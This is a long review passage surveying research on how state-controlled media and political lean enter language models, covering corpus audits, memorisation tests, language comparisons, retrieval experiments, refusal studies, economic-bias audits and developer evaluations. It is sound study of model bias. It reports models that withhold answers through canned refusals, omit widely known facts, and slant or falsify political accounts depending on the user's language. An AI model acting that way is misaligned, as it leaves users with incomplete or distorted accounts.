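The people who build vintage models know roughly what text they used, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the training text of ChatGPT and Claude secret, so outsiders can't check how much of it came from a controlled press. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied the question indirectly in the six studies of *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They looked for Chinese state media in a public corpus and for traces of it in commercial models. They also added it to a smaller model's training to see what changed, then looked for the same change in commercial models by comparing answers in Chinese and English, first to their own questions and then to real users' questions. Finally, they looked for a similar pattern in 37 other countries. They don't claim that any one study settles the matter.

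State-coordinated media here means news that a government scripts or curates. The Chinese sample consisted of 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

### State media in public corpora

Waight and colleagues compared these articles with the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus of web pages. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged that in 86% and 95% of them, respectively, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source.

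Just over 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The match rate was between 3.28% and 23.98%, depending on the keyword, for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and close to the average for documents about football or the weather.

The rates for political subjects matter more than the average, because Churina and colleagues found that a model's answers on a subject shift with the share of false text about it. The count, however, measures how much of the text on a subject repeats the government's wording. Some of that text may be accurate, such as a report that a party congress took place.

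Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted by website instead. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, taken from the public web corpora FineWeb and FineWeb-2. About half of the articles are repeat copies from different crawls. The dataset covers news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including independent public broadcasters, and has a separate label for whether the government controls what the outlet publishes.

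| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Controlled outlets therefore supply about 10% of the Uyghur pages. These outlets aren't necessarily all Chinese, because in 2025 the database behind the labels reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled.

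For Chinese, Li and colleagues found that only 0.2% of pages came from state media, compared with 1.64% in CulturaX. The method of counting probably explains much of the difference. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news websites, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the corpora and the lists of outlets differ. Still, a count by website misses text that other sites have copied, and a developer who tried to exclude propaganda by blocking official sites would miss it too.

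In English, state media never made up more than about 0.6% of the pages in a crawl. Within that small share, the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump, from about 60%, came mainly from independent outlets blocking the programs that collect web pages. A corpus can thus become more one-sided without any government publishing more. (These figures apply the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.)

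### Memorised phrases in commercial models

A model may reproduce parts of its training corpus even if the company keeps that corpus secret. Waight and colleagues selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and checked whether each model produced something very close to the remaining ten.

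The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web. The state media phrases were also harder to predict word by word, so general knowledge of Chinese doesn't explain the result.

The team chose phrases that recur across many articles, and models memorise repeated text best, so these percentages don't estimate how much state media the companies used. A model might also have learned a phrase from a foreign newspaper that quoted it. The test is good evidence that the wording was in the training text, but it can't show whether that wording affected the model's answers to political questions.

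### Adding scripted news to a model's training

To test the effect directly, the team used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its original training. They continued its pretraining in three separate versions:

- one on scripted news articles;
- one on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched by topic, year and length;
- one on ordinary Chinese web text, without documents that matched the state-coordinated sample.

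All the versions then received the same English training in how to answer questions. Researchers asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the version's answer with that of the original model, which had received only the English training, and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had no effect, each model's answer should be picked about half the time.

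After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

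This is the strongest evidence of causation in the six studies, because the researchers chose the text and kept everything else the same. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial model. Llama trained on the Chinese news at the end of its pretraining, and the text a model trains on last tends to influence it more. A commercial developer would scatter the same articles through a far larger corpus.

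The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, including those written in traditional characters, and weaker in languages that share fewer written characters with the training text. English answers shifted too, but less. Slocum and colleagues found no such dependence on language when they planted false claims in English and asked about them in Korean or Arabic. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Llama 2 was weak in Chinese to begin with and a general attitude towards a government may carry over between languages differently from a single claim.

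### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media had the same effect on commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each answer was originally in, chose the more favourable answer in each pair.

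When the question was about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

The team then repeated the comparison on more models, with another model as the judge. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. In both the Claude and GPT families, the larger or more capable model showed the bigger difference. Using a sample of human ratings to correct for the judge's errors hardly changed the results. Several models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when the prompt was in Chinese.

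Questions written by researchers can exaggerate a problem that users seldom meet, so the team collected 822 prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer websites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every commercial model they tested was again more favourable in Chinese. However, the team estimated from a sample that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the ChatGPT dataset concerned Chinese politics, and that roughly half of those asked the model to write something, such as a school essay.

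Chinese and English differ in many ways besides their press, so comparing a model's answers in the two languages doesn't isolate the press's influence. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt avoided part of this problem by comparing simplified Chinese characters, used mainly in mainland China, with traditional ones, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A question can keep the same wording and grammar in both scripts. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, its answer mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in traditional characters described mass detention and genocide.

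They asked seven Western models about 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and imprisoned dissidents, and used 491 ordinary nouns as a control. A difference that also appears for ordinary nouns is hard to attribute to censorship.

The results were less clear than the example. The study used a classifier trained to distinguish a censored Chinese encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. For four of the models, it labelled more answers in simplified characters as censored than answers in traditional characters, but one of those models, Llama 3.2, also showed a significant difference for the ordinary nouns. For both Claude models, almost none of the simplified answers resembled the censored encyclopedia but many of the traditional ones did, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. On a separate measure of how opinionated the answers were, simplified answers were more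 neutral for four models, two of which also differed on the control nouns. No model showed a difference on both measures without also showing one on a control.

Refusals are even harder to interpret. The seven models together refused 9,835 times in traditional characters and 7,850 times in simplified ones, the opposite of what one would expect if they had simply absorbed mainland censorship. Sexual terms produced the most refusals, so ordinary content rules probably explain many of them.

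Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of censorship from the effects of cultural differences or the amount of training text in each script. Their comparison may also understate that effect, since training Llama on text in simplified characters also changed its answers in traditional characters.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

Because China might be a special case, Waight and colleagues chose 37 other countries for their last study, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The press in such a country is likely to supply much of the text about the country's politics in that language. The researchers asked four commercial models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. Another model judged which answer was more favourable.

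The researchers measured press freedom with an index from Reporters Without Borders, a campaign group. The index runs from 0 to 100 and combines questionnaires on topics such as law, politics and journalists' safety with counts of abuses against journalists. They averaged the scores for 2022 and 2023.

The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models were sometimes less favourable in the national language. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. Most other measures of media freedom also gave similar results.

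The researchers also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If a language made a model more positive about governments in general, the same pattern should have appeared. It mostly didn't, although answers in the languages of countries with a less free press were also somewhat more favourable to China.

Press freedom doesn't measure how much state media a corpus contains. A government can produce favourable coverage by filling newspapers with praise or by preventing criticism, and either would give the same result here. Countries with a free press also differ in wealth and in how much text they publish online. With only 37 countries, six of them in the lowest category, these influences are hard to separate.

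### Rival explanations

Part of the explanation could be that people who write in Chinese are more favourable to China even without government involvement. In the Llama experiment, ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favourable. But a general attitude among Chinese speakers wouldn't explain why scripted articles had a larger effect than unscripted ones on similar subjects. If people everywhere wrote more warmly about their country in their own language, the difference should also have appeared where the press is free.

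However, the ordinary web text doesn't show what Chinese people would write without censorship. Removing state-coordinated documents from a corpus doesn't restore the criticism that censors deleted or that people never dared to publish.

Developers' choices are another possible explanation. A company might train its model to be more cautious about politics in one language than in another, or do less post-training in languages with fewer users. This can't explain the differences between the versions of Llama, which all received the same post-training, but it could contribute to the differences in commercial models. To explain the results for the 37 countries, these choices would have to make answers kinder to a government in its own language while leaving most answers about the United States unaffected. That seems unlikely to happen by accident, and it's hard to see why OpenAI and Anthropic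 would do it on purpose.

A model might also adjust its answer to the likely reader. Someone who asks about Xi Jinping in Chinese may, on average, want a different answer from someone who asks in English, and both pretraining and post-training could teach a model to reflect that difference. None of the comparisons between languages rules this out. A model that has learned the criticism but omits it for some readers would need a different correction from one that has learned a one-sided account.

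The influence of state media on training text is the best single explanation of the six studies together, as Waight and colleagues argue. Other explanations can account for one or two of the results, but not easily for the rest. The size of this influence is unknown. Measuring it in GPT-4o would require training the same model again without the state media, and only the developer has the corpus. Even Manski's bounds for selected data require an estimate of how much is missing.

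These studies also measure whether an answer is favourable, not whether it is correct. English answers can be wrong, and on some questions a more favourable Chinese answer could be closer to the facts. The comparison shows that the language a user chooses affects the account they receive, but judging which account is more accurate requires independent evidence about each claim.

The article's figures come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, but the team says it replicated the memorisation test and the comparisons between languages and countries on the newest models available at publication. Developers could remove the difference between languages without removing the influence, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers.

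### State media in search results

A model can also get state media from a retrieval system when it answers a question. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to choose which claimant each territory belongs to, and they asked in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it.

In some tests, the model received articles only from the state media of the country whose language the question used, and in others from all the claimants. The researchers also compared articles in a country's own language, aimed mostly at domestic readers, with articles in English, aimed mostly at foreigners.

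Answers in different languages diverged most when each question came with the relevant country's English-language articles. On average, a Spanish-speaking user would get a more polarised answer if the system retrieved only English articles from a Spanish-speaking government's outlets than if it retrieved their Spanish ones. Either the English articles are more one-sided or claims in English influence the models' answers more, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

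Supplying articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent between languages. It also lowered the agreement between the models' English answers and Wikipedia more than any other arrangement. State media in general reduced this agreement in eight of 16 tests and raised it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight tests, which is expected because the answers were scored against Wikipedia. Some of these questions have a factual part, such as which government controls the territory, and a part on which the claimants' values differ.

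The number of articles available from each side may also matter. In a case study of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, the researchers found 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. A search that treats every article equally would tend to return the Russian version.

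### Missing text and withheld answers

A chatbot may fail to mention a massacre because its training text left it out or because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues examined refusals and omissions in 14 models' answers to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Most of the answers came from the dataset that Buyl and colleagues had collected.

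The study sorted refusals by how the system produced them. Sometimes the system returns an error or gives many different people the same canned reply, either of which suggests a filter outside the model. In the remaining cases, the model writes its own refusal.

Only 3.3% of all answers were refusals, but the rate varied greatly with the model and the birthplace of the person:

| Model | Born in China | Born in Russia | Born in the United States |
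|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2.5 (China) | 5.8% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (China) | 6.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Wenxiaoyan (China) | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| GigaChat (Russia) | 15.8% | 38.1% | 16.0% |
| YandexGPT (Russia) | 21.1% | 30.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, default filters (US) | 0.9% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

GigaChat refused 33.5% of requests in Russian and 7.5% in English, nearly always with a canned reply. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain this, since a Russian company's model was presumably trained on plenty of Russian text about Russian politicians. Google's filters similarly withheld answers about American politicians, so the practice isn't limited to companies in authoritarian countries.

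Qwen's refusals are harder to classify because the model itself generated all of them. Some refusals of this kind state only that the model has no information about the person. Noels and colleagues admit that their method can't distinguish a model that lacks information from one trained to withhold it.

To find omissions, the researchers checked whether each answer mentioned crimes or contributions that at least 80% of the models mentioned for the same person. Wenxiaoyan never refused to discuss a Chinese figure, but it left out a widely mentioned accusation for three of the nine Chinese figures who had one. The sample is this small because the models rarely agreed about accusations against Chinese figures. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also shorter than most, which makes incidental omissions more likely.

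Comparing models can show that one developer's model omits a fact the others agree on. If censorship has kept the fact out of every model's training text, this test won't detect the omission, because no model would mention it.

Getting the model to state the fact is better evidence that it was withholding it. Casademunt and colleagues did this with Chinese models that censor sensitive subjects but occasionally answer correctly. If a model names the victims of a massacre in one answer out of a hundred, with no search results to copy from, its developers can't plausibly say that the training data contained nothing about them. With an open model, researchers can also question the base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

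It is harder to show that text was absent from the training data. A model may fail to produce a fact in a hundred attempts because the fact wasn't in its training data, because the model didn't retain it, or because training suppresses it very effectively. Researchers can find out whether the text was there by searching the corpus, as they can with CulturaX and FineWeb. For a commercial model, they would need the developer to let them search.

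## Audits of answers to contested political and economic questions

Waight and colleagues measured how favourable a model's answers were to a government, and most audits of political bias similarly record which way an answer leans. A lean proves an error only if the question has a right answer, but many political questions have a right answer only in part.

Economists can estimate how many jobs a particular rise in a country's minimum wage would eliminate and how much the remaining workers would gain. Even if they agreed that it would give 95 low-paid workers an extra $40 a week and put five others out of work, some people would still support the rise and others would oppose it, because people differ in how they weigh a modest gain for many against a heavy loss for a few.

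A chatbot that recommends the rise might have underestimated the job losses, which is an error. Or it might have estimated them correctly and given more weight to the 95 workers who gain, which isn't an error. An auditor who records only that the answer leans left can't tell which of these happened.

### Economic questions with a published finding

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the factual part separately. They started with 10,490 causal findings from leading economics and finance journals. For each one, a model read a paragraph about the setting and predicted whether the cause raised the outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. The published result served as the right answer.

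The researchers asked four language models what result supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. They classed a finding as contested if the models' majority answers for the two sides differed. The effect of a minimum wage on employment is contested, while the effect of research spending on a firm's productivity is not. Of the 1,056 contested findings, 507 matched the pro-intervention expectation, 371 matched the pro-market one, and the rest matched neither. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications; one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%.

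All 20 models did worse on contested findings than on the others. On average, they were right 70.3% of the time when the published result favoured intervention and 59.8% when it favoured markets. Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the result favoured intervention. The average gap was 20.2 percentage points in healthcare but 1.0 in trade, where there were few findings to test. Comparing only questions of similar difficulty reduced the overall gap from 10.5 points to 9.5, although the difficulty ratings came from another language model.

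Lee and colleagues describe this gap as a systematic bias, but a model could produce much of it just by learning what economists usually find. About 58% of the results that matched either side favoured intervention. A model that knew the answer to 30% of the questions and guessed the rest in that proportion would be right on 70.4% of the questions where the result favoured intervention (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577) and 59.6% of the others, almost exactly the averages for the 20 models. Of the real models' predictions, 59.5% favoured intervention, close to the share of results that did.

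The close match is partly luck, since real models can also answer "none" or "mixed", but it makes the average gap weak evidence that models lean further than the published research does. Some individual models, such as Qwen3-8B, are harder to explain in this way. Its gap of 20.3 points was larger than guessing in proportion could produce, though always picking the more common direction when unsure could produce it.

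Whatever the cause of the gap, someone who relies on such a model to summarise the evidence will get a wrong answer more often when the evidence favours markets, and the model's overall accuracy won't show this difference.

Part of the lean was present before post-training. Lee and colleagues tested the base versions of two Qwen models and found gaps of 11.5 and 9.9 points. After post-training, both models were more accurate overall, but the gaps had grown to 16.4 and 20.3 points.

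Putting one worked example in the prompt did little to correct the lean. On questions where the market-friendly answer was right, that answer was on average 4.6 points less common with a market-friendly example than with no example, although the example should have had the opposite effect. The two conditions didn't use exactly the same questions.

Newer models leaned less, and some leaned slightly the other way:

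| Model | Right when finding favoured intervention | Right when finding favoured markets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 58.0% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Grok 3 | 75.7% | 66.6% | +9.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.3% | 65.5% | +9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 55.8% | +12.8 |
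| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |

The gap may have closed for Gemini because a model with more knowledge guesses less. This explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6, which was no more accurate overall than GPT-5.2 on these questions but leaned the other way. Differences in how the companies train their models presumably matter too, but the companies don't publish enough detail to check.

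### Whether the published research is itself skewed

Treating journal results as the right answers assumes that journals publish a fair sample of what economists find. Suppose economists complete 100 sound studies, 50 favouring intervention and 50 favouring markets. If journals publish 40 of the first group and 30 of the second, 57% of the published results favour intervention, even though every one could be correct for the place and period it covers. A model trained on those journals would learn to predict that proportion, and a test built from the same journals would reward it.

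Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of selection could have skewed their standard. When they adjusted for the mix of positive, negative and null effects in the test, the advantage of findings that favour intervention shrank by about a tenth. That doesn't show whether journals reject market-friendly results more or less often than the opposite kind, and, as with Manski's suppressed reports, the published results can't show it either. Trials that economists register in advance and report whatever the result would make a better standard, but many economic policies are hard to test in a trial.

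The standard is still much better than none, but it covers only narrow claims, such as what one rise did to employment in one state. A model could get all of these right and still give poor advice on a rise somewhere else.

### Leans without a right answer

Most audits have no such standard. Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe thousands of political figures, rather than to give their opinions, and didn't hint at the purpose. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated how positively the writer seemed to view the person. This method resembles ordinary use more closely than a political quiz does. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, criticises quizzes for forcing models to choose from fixed answers, which users rarely do.

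The largest differences between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese concerned people whom the two governments view differently. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models within each country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Both answered in English, so language can't explain that difference.

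Buyl and colleagues conclude that models reflect their creators' ideology to some extent, but they do not try to identify the cause. A company could shape a model deliberately or choose training text that happens to lean one way.

The measured lean also depends on the task. *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) had four models write neutral summaries of centrist news reports on 1,018 events, then compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. The summaries were mostly about equally close to both, but Gemini's were slightly closer to the right. When the models voted on past United Nations resolutions, Gemini agreed with the United States less than with almost any other member. These studies used different versions of Gemini, so it may have changed. But a model can also praise progressive politicians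 while summarising the news in language closer to a conservative newspaper's, and a single score for "political bias" would not capture both.

For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral in March 2025 to rate six world leaders and several countries on a five-point scale. The models didn't simply put their home countries first. DeepSeek rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi Jinping, and Taiwan and Japan above China. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did. But DeepSeek rated Xi and Vladimir Putin higher than the Western models did, and it rated Xi higher in Chinese than in English.

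Chang and colleagues then tested whether a favourable attitude leads to factual errors. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold an opinion of a leader, ranging from very unfavourable to very favourable, and asked how far the models agreed with false statements about that leader. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin rides bears. The pattern was weaker for hostile falsehoods. GPT-4o's agreement with them changed much less, and DeepSeek's hardly changed for Xi and Macron.

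These results are suggestive, but a model that has been told to admire Putin may agree with the bear story because it is role-playing. The researchers used only one flattering and one hostile statement for each leader, and some statements combined praise with factual claims. One called Volodymyr Zelenskyy the "hero of our time" and claimed that he personally led combat missions, so a model might agree with only the first half.

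### The same statement from a different author

An auditor can find some faults without knowing the right answer, by changing something that shouldn't affect the model's response. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt named no author, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, to someone from France, China or the United States, or to a language model.

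When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. It fell most for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, by 6.2% over all topics and 24.4% on international relations. On international relations, it fell by 14.2% for Grok 2 and 2.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini, while the fall for Mistral was too small to rule out chance.

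DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. But the author's nationality doesn't weaken the argument for independence. If anything, people usually give a claim more credit when its author had reason not to make it.

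An author's identity is sometimes relevant. A reader deciding whether to believe a report of a famine can reasonably ask who wrote it and whether they were there. But the models in this experiment were rating arguments, mostly about policy, and the author's nationality was almost no help in judging whether an argument was good.

For statements about the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more when the author was Chinese and slightly less when the author was American, so the effect wasn't a uniform bias against Chinese authors either. These results show that the models' verdicts are inconsistent, but not which verdict is correct, since DeepSeek's 85% could be as far from a reasonable assessment as its 0%.

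### Where a lean comes from

One possible source is the training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the corpora of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

Political documents made up about 5% of the pretraining samples. In every sample, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. In the post-training data, which was available only for OLMo 3, political documents were rarer but more one-sided, with a ratio of 6.3 to one among the examples of good answers. The sorting method missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

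Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, they calculated how far documents in favour outnumbered documents against. They also asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting guides, each in many different wordings. The correlation between the balance of documents and the models' answers averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. It was already strong in OLMo 3's base model.

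This fits the gap that Lee and colleagues found in base models, but it doesn't prove that the training text caused the lean. Each correlation is based on only eight issues. The pretraining corpora are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match a corpus it was never trained on almost as well. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change the balance of the text and retrain the model, much as Waight and colleagues did with scripted Chinese news.

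A skewed ratio of opinions in training data is not in itself a distortion. If twice as many documents support a higher minimum wage as oppose it, that reflects who writes online and what they choose to write about, but it doesn't show whether the supporters are wrong about the effect on employment.

### Developers' tests of their own models

Developers also test their own models for political bias, and they define it differently from Lee and colleagues. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should be objective by default and have no political bias. MediaPost reports that bias most often appeared as a political opinion the model presented as its own, coverage of only one side, or language that amplified the user's slant. OpenAI also looked for refusals and for replies that dismissed the user's view, but found few.

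According to a summary by PulseAugur, *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*, OpenAI's test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses showed political bias. That estimate includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in fifty were political, fewer than 0.5% of political responses would be biased.

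Anthropic's November 2025 test uses pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from the left and from the right. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay supporting a higher minimum wage and the other for an essay opposing it. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the test measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. A news report, *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*, gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

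Anthropic designed the test and a Claude model graded it, but Anthropic reported slightly higher scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%) than for Claude. A conflict of interest can still arise without dishonesty, because a company that has trained its model towards one idea of fairness will naturally test for the same idea. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for answers that don't reveal whether it is conservative or liberal, so it would be surprising if Claude did badly.

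To help deal with this conflict of interest, Anthropic published the test so that others could run it, and used GPT-5 to grade 250 of the prompts again. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one of the answers seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether Llama deserved its low score therefore depends partly on which grader's standard of fairness is right. Axios reports that Anthropic itself says there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

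Political pressure gives companies another reason to publish good results. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's announcement with the Trump administration's campaign against what it calls "woke AI". Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", and the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to add this requirement to their purchasing policies.

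Neither company's test measures whether the answers are true. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, points out that OpenAI talks about objectivity but largely measured how the model behaves towards the user. Suppose one user asks for the case that minimum wages never reduce employment, and another for the case that they always do. A model that writes two equally persuasive essays is even-handed, even if both claims are false. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 had gaps of about ten points in the economic audit despite the improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5, so a buyer would need both kinds of test.

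### Whether neutrality is possible

Tijl De Bie, who worked on the study by Buyl and colleagues, thinks neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". Interviewed for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), he argues that people from different cultures disagree about what is neutral on a given issue, and that any answer has to emphasise some things over others. For instance, a description of Edward Snowden must mention first either the secret surveillance he exposed or the law he broke. Buyl and colleagues cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who prefers openly competing views to a single supposedly neutral one. They also warn that governments could abuse a legal requirement to be neutral.

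Developers can reduce bias without defining perfect neutrality. For example, it is clear without such a definition that a model should give an argument the same rating whether its author is French or Chinese. Harrison (2025) describes a study, co-written by the Stanford economist Andrew Hall, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted. If people who disagree about politics agree on which answer is fairer, then "fairer" has some meaning even without a precise definition.

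However, this agreement was between American parties, and an answer halfway between their positions on healthcare could look extreme in Norway. Trust is also a poor measure of accuracy, since readers of a controlled newspaper may trust it too.

De Bie would treat models more like the press, with many competing developers. Buyl and colleagues want companies to disclose the choices that shape the slant of a model's answers. These measures would help people who consult several models. They would do less for someone who picks the model whose answers they already agree with, and they would not correct a factual error that all the models share.

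### Answering when values differ

A developer still has to decide what a model should do when someone asks whether to raise the minimum wage. The model could present several views, with the strongest reasons for each. This suits users who haven't made up their minds, but somebody has to choose which views to include. Ceron and colleagues note that giving every opinion an equal opportunity would mean including apologies for Nazism. Presenting two sides can also make a factual question look open when the evidence has settled it.

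Alternatively, the model can answer under a stated value, supporting the rise if the priority is to raise the incomes of most low-paid workers and opposing it if the priority is to avoid anyone losing a job. This makes the value judgment visible and lets the user replace it, much as a relief agency can set its own threshold for sending grain. The estimate of job losses should stay the same whichever value the user chooses. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that users' settings for tone and style don't change the facts. This is worth checking when the setting is an opinion, because Chang and colleagues' models agreed with more flattering falsehoods after being told to favour a leader.

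The model could instead report how opinion is distributed, for example that 60% of adults in a survey supported the rise. Anyone can check that claim against the survey. The model should look the figure up, because the balance of opinion in its training text reflects who writes most. But a majority can be wrong, and the result depends on whose opinions the survey counts. In a country with a controlled press, the survey may mainly measure what the newspapers have told people.

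Finally, the model can decline to give a verdict. This limits a company's influence over millions of users, but a complete refusal also withholds the facts they need to decide for themselves. Refusals can also be partisan, if a model declines to criticise one side's politicians but not the other's. OpenAI and Anthropic both include refusals in their tests for reasons like this. A narrower refusal avoids most of the problem. The model estimates the jobs lost and the wages gained, states its uncertainty about each, and leaves the user to decide whether the trade-off is worth it.

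## Trials of calibration and abstention

If a model estimates with 80% confidence that raising the minimum wage would eliminate 5% of jobs, that confidence is useful only if about 80% of the estimates it makes with that confidence are right. Researchers have tried adjusting the confidence scores of models after training, training models to report their confidence more accurately, and withholding answers when confidence is too low. They have mostly tested these methods on trivia and mathematics, where few people have a motive to falsify the answers.

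### Obtaining and correcting a confidence

One way to obtain a confidence is from the model's token probabilities. Terven and colleagues showed Qwen3-14B a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and compared the model's scores for the tokens "True" and "False". These scores, called logits, are the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. If the logit for "True" is higher than the logit for "False" by $z$, the confidence is

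$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

A user can also ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. Terven and colleagues cite evidence that the stated figure is often too high, and *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make overconfident wording worse. Another option is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If a model guesses a birthday at random, two answers have only a 1 in 365 chance of matching, so agreement suggests that it isn't guessing.

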